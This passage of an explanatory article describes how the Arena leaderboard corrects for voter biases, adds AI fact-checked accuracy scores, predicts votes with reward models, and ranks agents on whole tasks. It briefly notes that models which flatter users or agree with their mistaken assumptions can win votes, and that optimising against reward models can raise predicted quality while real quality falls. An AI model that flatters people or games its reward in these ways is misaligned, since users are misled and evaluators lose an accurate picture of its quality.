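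Arena uses the same technique for other biases. In May 2026, it began counting votes from battles that interrupt an ordinary conversation with one model. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model in the earlier conversation. Arena added a term for each bias.

Style control can only adjust for the four features it measures, which don't include emojis, a confident tone or flattery. If a model agrees with a user's mistaken assumption and wins the vote, the win counts as evidence of quality in the formula.

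The adjustment can also remove credit for useful content, because the formula applies the same correction whether a longer answer is padded or contains a step the user needed. The effect of style also depends on the kind of question. Arena found in August 2025 that style influenced votes differently for web-search answers, and it stopped adjusting its web-search leaderboard for style by default.

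Evidence on how often voters choose the wrong answer is poor. Surge AI checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about what you would expect if both sets of judgments were random. But random votes couldn't separate models as clearly as Arena's intervals do, so the votes must contain some information. They may partly reflect a shared preference for answers that look impressive.

In July 2026, Arena began measuring accuracy directly. For a random sample of battles, software extracts the factual claims from both answers, and AI agents search the web to estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins on accuracy. An optional ranking combines these results with the human votes, giving accuracy a weight of 25%.

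This research covered more than two million claims, and about 87% of those in the text ranking were true. Most of the top models lost points as the weight on accuracy increased. OpenAI's and xAI's models rose or stayed level, Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell sharply. Accuracy and human preference had only a weak positive correlation.

A reader who can't verify a model's answers should therefore also look at the combined ranking. It has limits too, because the AI fact-checkers can be wrong and they ignore claims that a web search can't settle.

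### Ratings without votes

Arena no longer relies entirely on votes. Collecting votes for a new model takes time, so in July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, AutoEval ranks models using reward models trained on users' past preferences. Its ratings are available immediately, but they are predictions of votes. Optimising for them carries the same risk as in the reward-model experiments, where predicted quality kept rising after quality on the reference measure had started to fall.

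The ranking of agents, which started in June 2026, uses a different method. A user gives the agent a whole job, such as debugging a program or preparing a spreadsheet, and Arena randomly chooses the model that does it. Because of the random choice, each model gets a similar mix of users and jobs on average. A model's score on each measure is then

average result with this model − average result with a model chosen at random

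Arena calculates this for several measures, gives 95% intervals, and averages the measures into an overall score. The original five were:

- whether the user marked the job as a success
- whether the user's comments contained more praise than complaint
- whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out
- how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command
- whether the agent tried to use a tool that didn't exist

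These measures cover work that a quick vote between two answers can't assess. In one week, users gave the agents more than 160,000 tasks, and about three quarters of sessions used at least one tool. Some of the measures still depend on the user's opinion, though, and an agent can be praised for a report with errors that nobody has noticed.

A small lead on the agent ranking can also depend on how Arena defines a mistake, even when the random assignment is fair. Arena's measure of failed commands originally covered only sessions in which something had gone wrong, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit for it. In October 2026, Arena replaced this measure with the number of failures per command, and many models' scores shifted. Two weeks earlier, it had corrected a similar flaw in its measure of fixed mistakes.
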